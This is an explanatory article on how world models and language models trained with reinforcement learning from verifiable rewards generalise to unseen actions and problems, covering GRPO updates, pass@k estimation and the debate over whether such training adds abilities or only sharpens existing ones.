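# How Reinforcement-Trained Language Models and World Models Generalise to Unseen Actions

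## World models, reinforcement learning and unseen actions

A world model is a computer model that predicts what happens in an environment after an action. The environment may be a table with a robot arm over it, a video game, a website or a game played in text. Written out, the model estimates a conditional probability:

p(next state | history, action)

The history is everything observed and done so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives almost the same definition, but with the next observation in place of the next state, because an agent rarely sees the whole state of its surroundings. Some researchers use "world model" more loosely, applying it to video generators that continue a clip without taking an action as input. Such a generator averages over what the people in its training footage tended to do, so it cannot be used to compare two actions.

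A world model also differs from a policy, the part of an agent that picks actions. A policy takes the history and a goal and returns an action, while a world model takes the history and an action and predicts the consequence. In most settings, the goal does not affect the consequence once the action is fixed.

A language world model is a world model whose states, actions and predictions are all text. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses text games in which a state is a structured record of objects and their properties, such as a dish marked "dirty", and an action is a phrase such as "clean the dish". It treats video the same way, after converting frames into discrete tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes.

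World models have three main uses. In planning, an agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the agent carries out the one whose outcome scores best. In policy testing, engineers run a robot's policy inside the model instead of on the real robot and count its successes. In training, an agent practises on simulated experience. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) does this with a system called Dreamer 4. All three uses depend on predictions for actions that nobody took. A planner that compares five possible clicks will make only one of them, and a half-trained policy will try moves that no human demonstrator would have made.

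### Learning from the record and learning from a score

The usual training data is a log of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken in it and what followed. These data are factual, in that each transition shows only the outcome of the action taken.

The simplest way to train on such a log is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model reads the state and the action, and training raises the probability of the recorded next state, token by token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this per-token update with reinforcement learning, which scores a response as a whole. The difference matters for a world model because a predicted state can match the record in nearly every token and still be wrong about the one thing the action changed.

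Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own sampled outputs, scored by a rule or by comparison with a known answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model, which imitates human preferences, with a function that checks whether a response is correct. Responses that passed the check earned a fixed reward and the rest earned nothing, while a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point. The first tasks were mathematics problems with known answers and instruction-following tasks that a program could check.

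A log of transitions fits this scheme well because the state and action serve as the question and the recorded next state serves as the answer. Wu and colleagues used exact match as one reward for text games. For web pages, they used a graded score that combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model found. For video, they used the negative of the image error.

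When RLVR trains a world model on a log, the model tries different predictions for each logged action, rather than different actions as a reinforcement learning agent usually does. The log records outcomes only for the actions somebody took, so unless the trainers can rerun the environment, RLVR uses the same evidence about the world as SFT does, though in a different way.

### One update, step by step

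Wu and colleagues' experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. To see how one update works, suppose the log records a dirty dish, the action "clean the dish", and a next state in which the dish is clean and nothing else has changed.

1. The model samples a group of predictions for this one transition, here four. In A the dish is clean and all else is as before. In B the dish is still dirty. In C the dish is clean but the sponge has vanished from the record. D ends in the same state as A after a different chain of reasoning.
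2. The checker compares each with the true next state. Under exact match the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. The algorithm normalises the rewards within the group. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the one and dividing by the other gives +1, −1, −1, +1. These numbers are the advantages: how much better or worse each prediction did than its siblings.
4. Every token of a prediction, reasoning included, receives that prediction's advantage as its weight. The update makes A and D more probable and B and C less so.

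Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20 per cent, from its value at sampling time. The training objective also penalises distance from a reference copy of the model.

C earns the same reward as B in this example, although it got the dish right, which is one reason to prefer graded rewards. A more serious problem is that when all four predictions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal about which one is right. The method can only reinforce predictions that the model already samples occasionally. If the model gives the correct next state a 1 per cent chance, a group of four will contain it about 4 per cent of the time, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 47 per cent.

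According to Lambert, dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, the lone success gets an advantage of about +1.73, against +1 in the group above. A later variant drops the division, but this gives less weight to hard questions where a single sample succeeded.

### Counting successes over several tries

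Whether reinforcement learning adds an ability or only makes an existing one more reliable is a question about what the model could do beforehand, given enough tries. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

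pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. The estimator assumes that the samples are independent draws for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds violated when people count the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

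The choice of k can reverse a comparison between a base model (the model before the reinforcement learning being studied) and the trained model. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and the trained model solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Training has then raised average pass@1 from 0.1 to 0.45 but lowered average pass@50 from above 0.99 to 0.5. The rise at k = 1 is an example of sharpening, in which training increases the probability of correct answers that the base model could already produce.

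Pass@k can be misleading for world models when there are few possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", guessing by coin flip gives a pass@10 of 0.999. Large values of k are informative only when a lucky guess is unlikely, such as when the model must predict a full description of a room or web page.

### Four kinds of unseen action

An unseen action is one that is missing from the training data in some way, and what a model would need to predict its effect depends greatly on how it is missing.

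The mildest case is an unlogged pairing, in which a known action never appears in the log for a given state. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this case in *AnyGoal*. In Push-T, one of their base tasks, an agent must push a block to a target position. The expert demonstrations pair positions far from the block with movements towards it. In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent must stay away from the block, which requires combinations of familiar positions and movements that rarely occur together in the demonstrations. To define unlogged pairings exactly, they form all possible combinations of actions and the values that each state feature takes in the data. They call the combinations that never occur in the data the combinatorial gap.

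If experts nearly always take the same action in a given state, a model that ignores the action and predicts what usually happens next in that state fits the log as well as one that has learned what the action does. Accuracy on the training distribution cannot distinguish the two models, because their predictions differ only for actions the experts did not take.

An unseen action can also be a new combination or order of known actions. *H3-World* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a large video generator to follow commands that pair a character's movement with a camera movement. Nine character movements and sixteen camera movements give 144 pairs, of which 135 are valid. Only 83 of the valid pairs occur in the 291,264 training prompts, which leaves 52 unseen. Coverage is also uneven, with the 40 most common pairs making up 95.4 per cent of the prompts. *UniAction* (2026) uses training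 samples that each contain one form of action, such as a force or a hand pose, but its demonstrations mix these forms, both at once and one after another.

A third case is an action with a value outside the logged range, such as a harder push, a faster turn or a longer wait than any in the log. The model then has to extrapolate. Nam and colleagues exclude such values from their benchmark because predicting their effects may be more than one should expect of a model that has learned reusable dynamics. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a planner searching for the best push will not stay within the logged range unless someone builds in that limit. The encoding of actions can also prevent a model from representing out-of-range values. For robot video, Wu and colleagues divided each dimension of the action into 256 equal bins spanning the values in the dataset, so a value beyond that span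 has no bin of its own. A language world model can still take "200 newtons" as input, whether or not its prediction is accurate.

The last case is a new type of action that the model knows only from its description. Language world models make this possible because the prompt can state the rule for a verb that appears in no logged transition. Video models that take text input come close. Chen and colleagues found that the generator underlying H3-World followed coarse written instructions before any training on action data. It panned the camera steadily in one direction about as well as their adapted version did, but failed when the direction had to switch partway through the clip. The generator's vast video training data surely included panning shots, however, so panning was new as a control but its visual effect probably was not. A claim that an action is unseen by a pretrained model should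 therefore specify which stage of training lacked it.

A description also gives a model less information than a demonstration. *ShadowDancer* (2026) reports a video model that reproduced the swing of a two-handed sword, a weapon that a game modification added after training. The model received recorded clips that showed the effect of the swing, which a typed instruction such as "swing the sword" does not show.

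An unseen environment or task differs from all four cases, though papers often report all of them as generalisation. A new environment changes the surroundings, and perhaps the rules that determine what actions do, but the actions themselves may be familiar. The tests of Dreamer 4 included held-out parts of its world, to see whether the model's response to actions carried over. *World Action Planner* (2026) separates new object layouts from novel tasks in its robot experiments, and a robot could handle either with familiar movements.

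A new task changes only the goal. The correct prediction for a given state and action stays the same, so in principle a world model has nothing new to learn. In practice, a new goal can lead the agent to state-action pairs that never occurred under the old goal, as in the AnyGoal variants. A success rate on "unseen tasks" may therefore involve many unseen actions or none, and the only way to find out is to compare the actions taken with the training log.

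### Three questions about one door

Even once the kind of action is settled, the question "what does this action do?" can mean three things. For example, a door may open when someone turns the key or pushes it. The door has a lock inside whose condition nobody sees. For each attempt, a log records what the visitor did and whether the door opened.

The prediction question is whether the door will open when a visitor, behaving as visitors usually do, has just turned the key. Someone with the log can answer it by counting how often the door opened after a visitor turned the key. A model that fits the log well will give about the same answer.

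The interventional question is what would happen, on average over the hidden conditions, if a given action were taken. For example, how often would the door open if every visitor pushed it? If the visitors' choice between key and push is unrelated to the lock, the success rate of pushes in the log also gives this rate. But suppose people mostly push in the morning, when the lock happens to be loose, and the log omits the hour. Pushing will then look more effective than it is, and a model can predict the log perfectly while giving the wrong success rate for a rule of "always push".

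The counterfactual question concerns one event. On Tuesday at nine, a visitor turned the key and the door opened. Would it have opened if the visitor had pushed instead, with the lock in the same condition? The average over all mornings is no longer the right answer, because the key's success is evidence about the state of the lock at that moment. Data alone may not determine the answer, because the log records only one outcome for Tuesday at nine.

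Writers on world models sometimes conflate interventional and counterfactual questions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a one-step predictor from a simulator, and requires that "counterfactual edits" to actions change a simulator's forecasts in a stable and sensible direction. This is a useful test of whether a model uses the action at all. But running the model forward with a different action answers, at best, the interventional question, unless something also holds the hidden conditions fixed. Planning and testing policies normally require the interventional answer. The counterfactual answer matters for explaining a particular event, for example whether a robot dropped a cup because of its grip or because the cup was wet.

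The type of question and the kind of unseen action vary independently. Even a log with ten thousand pushes may not be enough to answer the question about Tuesday. "How often would a kick open the door?" is an interventional question even if the log contains no kicks, and an experimenter could answer it by kicking the door.

The subject took its present form in 2025, when Wu and colleagues combined the two difficulties. They reported that RLVR improved their world models on held-out data, but listed "counterfactual reasoning on OOD actions" as an open problem. Out-of-distribution (OOD) actions are drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Read strictly, the phrase requires a model to handle an action missing from the log while holding one event's hidden conditions fixed, though a looser reading requires only a sensible forecast for an unfamiliar action. Wu and colleagues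 wrote that RLVR had enabled language models to generalise beyond the domains they trained on, and that world models might benefit in the same way. They cited a single paper for that claim about language models, and researchers who study reasoning models disagree about whether it is true.

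## The case that reinforcement learning generalises beyond its training data

Optimists hold that a model rewarded for correct outcomes learns procedures that still work when the rules, subject or difficulty changes, while a model trained to copy answers mostly learns the answers. In the best-known experiment supporting this view, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under different rules.

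In the card game, the model is given four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this new rule. Every test hand contained at least one of these cards.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, one step at a time. During training it turned by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test, it had to choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" instead. The prompt listed the new options, but the model had not used them during this training.

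Each task had a text version and an image version. All runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned the answer format through some SFT. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation for each. All scores below are percentages for the changed rule.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
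|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card scores count hands solved within a few attempts, and the navigation scores count single correct steps. The starting model already used "left" and "right" correctly in 80.8% of steps, and further training to imitate compass answers cut this to 1.3%. RL's gains were much smaller than this fall, between 3 and 11 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL preserves the ability to follow a newly stated rule than that RL creates it. The new action words were also ordinary English words that must have appeared often in the model's pretraining data.

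RL gained more when only the appearance changed. In the image version, Chu and colleagues trained models on routes in New York and tested them on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The starting model completed 3 of them, the RL model 14 and the SFT model 2.

RL did need a suitable starting point. Without SFT, the model's answers were too rambling for the checker to score, and RL runs made no progress. RL also could not fix a checkpoint that SFT had already overfitted to the compass directions.

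### Why learning from outcomes might carry over

One proposed reason is that RL trains on the model's own samples. SFT raises the probability of an expert's text even where the model would never have written anything like it, which can require large changes to the model. RL only reweights text the model already produces, and it gives feedback on the model's own mistakes. Chu and colleagues found some support for this in the card game. With the same amount of computation, RL improved the score under changed rules by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per hand, and by 5.99 points when it had ten attempts with feedback from the checker.

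Another reason is that the reward doesn't depend on wording. Given the cards 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 correctly make 24. If the expert wrote the first, SFT makes the second less likely. An outcome reward gives both full reward, so there is less pressure on the model to fit details irrelevant to the task.

The third proposed reason is that RL moves the model less far from where it started. When the objective includes a penalty of strength β for distance from the base model, its optimum has a simple form:

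new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their relative proportions. The optimum of SFT is instead the distribution of the training answers, whatever the model did before. However, many recipes now set β to zero, so only clipping and the model's own sampling limit the drift. The collapse in navigation fits this explanation, but narrow training data could also have caused it.

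### Was the supervised training simply poor?

Critics of the contrast between RL and SFT attribute SFT's failures to its training data. Every navigation prompt in training listed compass directions, and every card prompt gave the face cards a value of 10. A model could fit these examples perfectly without using the rule. The expert answers in the card game also went from the cards to a finished equation, with no reasoning to imitate.

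Both criticisms are fair, and varied prompts or worked reasoning might well have helped SFT. But neither fully explains the gap, because the RL runs used the same fixed rule and terse answer format. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and performance under the new rule still fell. Those examples varied the attempts but not the rules, so the criticism about fixed prompts remains largely untested.

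Other work suggests that better data narrows the gap between SFT and RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* finds that SFT on long reasoning traces transfers to other domains under some conditions. Performance in those domains drops before recovering with longer training, so testing an early checkpoint can make a temporary dip look permanent. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT generalises much better when it trains on as many correct samples as RL does, and that a careful mixture of data works better than data from a larger model alone. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies vision-language models, proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. GRPO already does some filtering, since problems that the model always or never solves produce no update.

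Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, offer a partial test of the point about reasoning traces. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, either by SFT on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions or by RL on 5,000 mathematics problems. SFT and RL raised the score on AIME, a hard competition, by similar amounts, from 7.7 per cent to 14.8 and 14.3 respectively. But on MATH500, a set of easier problems, SFT lowered the score from 71.6 to 65.8, while RL raised it to 79.8. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, SFT cut the score from 43.4 to 10.1, and RL left it unchanged. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25 per cent, so part of that drop must come from unfinished or badly formatted answers.

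Worked solutions alone therefore did not make SFT generalise as well as RL. But the RL run sampled about 61,000 responses, while the SFT run made three passes over its 5,000 solutions. Critics object to this kind of mismatch. RL's advantage is well supported for commonly used training recipes, but it may not hold when SFT gets equally plentiful and varied data.

### Problems that the base model never solved

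A model that copes with a changed rule may be using abilities it had before reinforcement training. It would be stronger evidence if the trained model solved a problem that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, sampling eight answers per problem in each epoch. They then tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, including 265 that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts.

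After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training that number had fallen to 38, though the model had solved 134 at one or more of the six checkpoints tested.

Some of these successes are luck. A base model that solves a problem 0.3 per cent of the time will still fail all 256 attempts in nearly half of all tests. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each new result would be if training had not changed the success rate. In that case, the probability that all c successes from two batches of 256 samples would fall in the second batch is C(256, c) / C(512, c), which is one half for a single success and about 3 per cent for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single success and only 3 had five or more. Over all the checkpoints, 11 problems reached five successes at least once, but repeated testing also made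 lucky results more likely, so the evidence of improvement is firm for only a few problems.

Meanwhile, the final model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so overall pass@256 fell. Researchers who think RL mainly sharpens the base model cite declines of this kind. Chen and colleagues argue that a decline in the total does not rule out new abilities, and they explain it as overtraining. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is proportional to

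k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the probability that a single sampled answer is right, is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once one of the eight sampled answers is right, further training on that problem can therefore hardly improve pass@256. It can still concentrate probability on a few solutions and make others disappear. Most updates in standard RLVR go to such problems.

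To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Plain GRPO would have learned nothing from the failed problems, but Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a negative reward, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes and leaves more probability for everything else. The gain could come from new solutions, or equally from solutions the base model already produced on rare occasions. Some of the problems were also within the base model's reach. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, yet it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts.

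They also built a less drastic method that gives more weight to problems with few successes. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks, but the only large gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. Each result comes from a single training run on one 7-billion-parameter model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the same difficulty with unsolved problems. After 256 failures, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.2 per cent, so GRPO will rarely sample a correct answer to reinforce. Their method therefore adds outside help, in three rounds:

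1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows where its abilities currently end.
2. SFT on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model introduces methods for problems near that limit.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include some it can now solve.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times. These counts need some caution, because one model's reported benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems rather than the 86 counted.

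The larger difficulty is that Cai and colleagues did not report a model trained on the teacher's solutions alone, so RL's contribution is unclear. Their ordinary RLVR runs, which used no teacher, are more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, which is more than the curriculum achieved, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent. Some of the rises may also reflect better formatting, since Chen and colleagues found that early RLVR gains come partly from putting the answer where the checker reads it.

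### Combining skills the model already has

RL might also produce new skills by combining old ones, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). In a controlled synthetic setting, they found that if a model can already apply f and g separately, RL can teach it to apply one to the result of the other.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tests a similar idea on mathematics problems. It chains two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After RL on these pairs, models were much more accurate on chains of three than models trained on the original, separate problems. The scores were 69.4 per cent against 40.3 for models with 4 billion parameters, and 78.4 against 58.5 for those with 30 billion.

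Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained with RL generalised to games with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training, so they had learned more than a fixed set of patterns. But they learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with most of their steps on the right-hand side.

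The results are much worse when training covers the skills only separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on pairs of mathematical skills, but no training problem needed both skills. It reports scores that often exceeded 69 per cent on the individual skills, but the training barely helped with problems that combined them, except in a few cases where the skills were closely related. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

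*Select and Improve* (2026) disputes part of Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. Its tasks chain together small algebra problems. When the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements. RL brought no improvement when the SFT data had no chains, even though the model had the individual skills and the RL problems were chains. A likely reason is that a model earns no reward for chains if it never completes one.

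These studies suggest that a model can generalise from short combinations of skills to longer or differently shaped ones, provided it already combines skills some of the time. They give little reason to expect that training a model on single actions will prepare it for their combined effects.

### Transfer between mathematics and conversation

Training on one subject can also improve performance on another. Most comparisons change the prompts and the type of reward together, so it is unclear which caused the transfer. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests, and the reward came from either a checker with a reference answer or a learned reward model without one. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same RL algorithm.

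| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat did. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent. Better formatting does not explain the gains, because formatting errors were below 2 per cent to begin with.

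These results rule out the idea that models trained with RL merely memorise answers to their training problems. The source of the improvement is less clear. Very different prompts and rewards all lead to nearly the same mathematics score, and 1,000 prompts are enough for most of the gain, so RL may be bringing out one general ability that the base model already had. Yin and colleagues found that pass@k on AIME rose for every k up to 32, but larger values of k would be needed to settle whether the base model already had this ability.

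Varied training tasks also seem to help. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write 418 small puzzle environments, each with a program that generates problems and another that checks answers. RL on these puzzles, without any real mathematics data, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Using more environments improved results even when the number of training problems stayed the same. For a world model, this suggests that a log from many environments may be more useful than an equally long log from one.

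### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Experiments can only sample the situations a model might face, so a proof that RLVR generalises would be valuable. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower limit on a trained model's average reward for new prompts from the training distribution. Their method, a PAC-Bayes bound, rests on the idea that a model whose changes fit into a short description cannot have memorised much. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

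true average ≥ measured average − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled per prompt, and C is the length in bits of a compressed description of the changes that training made to the model.

Zhu and colleagues keep C small by training a teacher with RLVR, then training a student to match it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and finally rounding each number to one of five values. In mathematics, the student's changes fit into 7,726 bits, so with 456,285 training prompts the main part of the penalty is about 8 percentage points. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. However, the guarantee applies to the compressed student, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance, and not to the teacher.

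A second theorem covers a different distribution, but it requires a random sample of prompts from that distribution and a checker that can score the model's answers. The terms containing C then disappear, and m becomes the number of new test prompts. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the true average is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 2.4 points below the measured one. Across all twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, nine guaranteed scores were above the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, while the model trained to write database queries fell 4 points short of the base model on mathematics.

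This second result is a standard statistical limit on the error of a test score. It would hold equally for a model trained by SFT or not trained at all, as long as nobody used the test sample to choose the model. It accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but it can't be used to predict the score before the test or to draw conclusions about a third distribution or any single prompt. To apply it to a world model whose new distribution consists of actions missing from its log, someone must first carry out those actions in the relevant states and record what happens.

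## The case that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model

Sceptics reply that most of this improvement is sharpening, meaning that the trained model more reliably finds solutions the base model could already find, but few new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied the main evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

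The trade-off grew as training went on. In one of their own GRPO runs, Yue and colleagues tested the model on 821 held-out competition problems at several points (scores in per cent):

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

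Totals like these could hide problems that only the trained model solved, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. For 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, at least one of its answers had valid reasoning, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

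A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did clearly beat its base model at every k tested. Tests at large k can therefore detect a new ability when there is one.

### How the two curves can cross

Suppose a test has 60 routine problems and 40 awkward ones. The base model solves a routine problem 30 per cent of the time and an awkward one 2 per cent of the time. After training, the rates are 80 per cent for routine problems and 0.1 per cent for awkward ones. The average scores, in per cent, are then:

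| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.8 | 48.7 | 70.8 | 99.8 |
| Trained model | 48.0 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 69.0 |

Nearly all successes at k = 1 come from routine problems, where the trained model is much better. By k = 256 both models solve practically every routine problem, and the base model scores higher because it solves more of the others. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who will read one answer, and the base model for someone who can check hundreds.

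If training had left the success rate on the hard problems at 2 per cent, the trained model would have led at every k. A reversal can therefore happen only if training makes the model worse at some problems. An explanation has to cover both why training helps so little on hard problems and why it hurts performance on some of them.

### Why hard problems gain little and can get worse

GRPO learns nothing directly from a group with no correct answer. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculated that if a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. At 1 per cent the figure is 92 per cent, and at 0.2 per cent it is 98 per cent. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out that the model can then improve on the hardest problems only indirectly, through weight updates from easier problems.

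Those shared weights can also do harm. According to Zhou, updates on other problems narrow the model's output before it has sampled the rare correct solution often enough to reinforce it. The ideal objective does not require this narrowing, since its optimum makes every correct answer more likely.

Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate to find where GRPO reduced performance. Performance fell most on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves less than 10 per cent of the time but would probably solve at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 on these fell by 39 points. The drop disappeared under a modified method that kept the trained model close to the base model on any problem where eight base-model samples had all failed.

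The result fits the mechanism, but it is doubtful as independent confirmation because Zhou's base scores are identical to those of Yue and colleagues, and the GRPO scores are nearly identical. The paper also reports 654 lost problems in the boundary group but only 201 overall.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turns the argument about shared weights into a theorem. Liu represents a model as a set of solution strategies with probabilities that sum to one. Training multiplies the weight of each strategy according to its average success f over all problems:

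new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τf)

Here τ is the amount of training. Suppose strategy A always solves 60 per cent of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 40 per cent, and the base model uses each half the time. At τ = 20, the model uses B only 1.8 per cent of the time. Pass@1 rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, but the success rate on each problem that needs B falls from 50 to 1.8 per cent. Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can raise pass@1 without this loss.

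Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the theorem behind this conclusion assumes that the list of strategies, and how well each one works, are fixed, so it does not cover a model that invents a strategy during training or gets better at carrying one out.

### How firm is the reversal?

Many published reversals are small. In a typical example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, a drop of that size in pass@64 would amount to one problem.

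*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) set a stricter standard for crossovers. A trained model had to score significantly higher than its base model at some small k and significantly lower at some larger k, with error bands that account for all points on a curve reusing the same samples. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one model met the standard, by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

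Length limits complicate the comparison further. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang found no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off 31 per cent of the base model's answers and 12 per cent of the trained model's. At 32,000 tokens, the reversal was statistically clear. On 1,060 new competition problems with the same 32,000-token limit, two models of 1.5 billion parameters showed a reversal and two of 7 billion did not.

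Yang's controlled experiment is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Four GRPO runs from the same small base model all fell behind it at about k = 200 on 3,000 new problems and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

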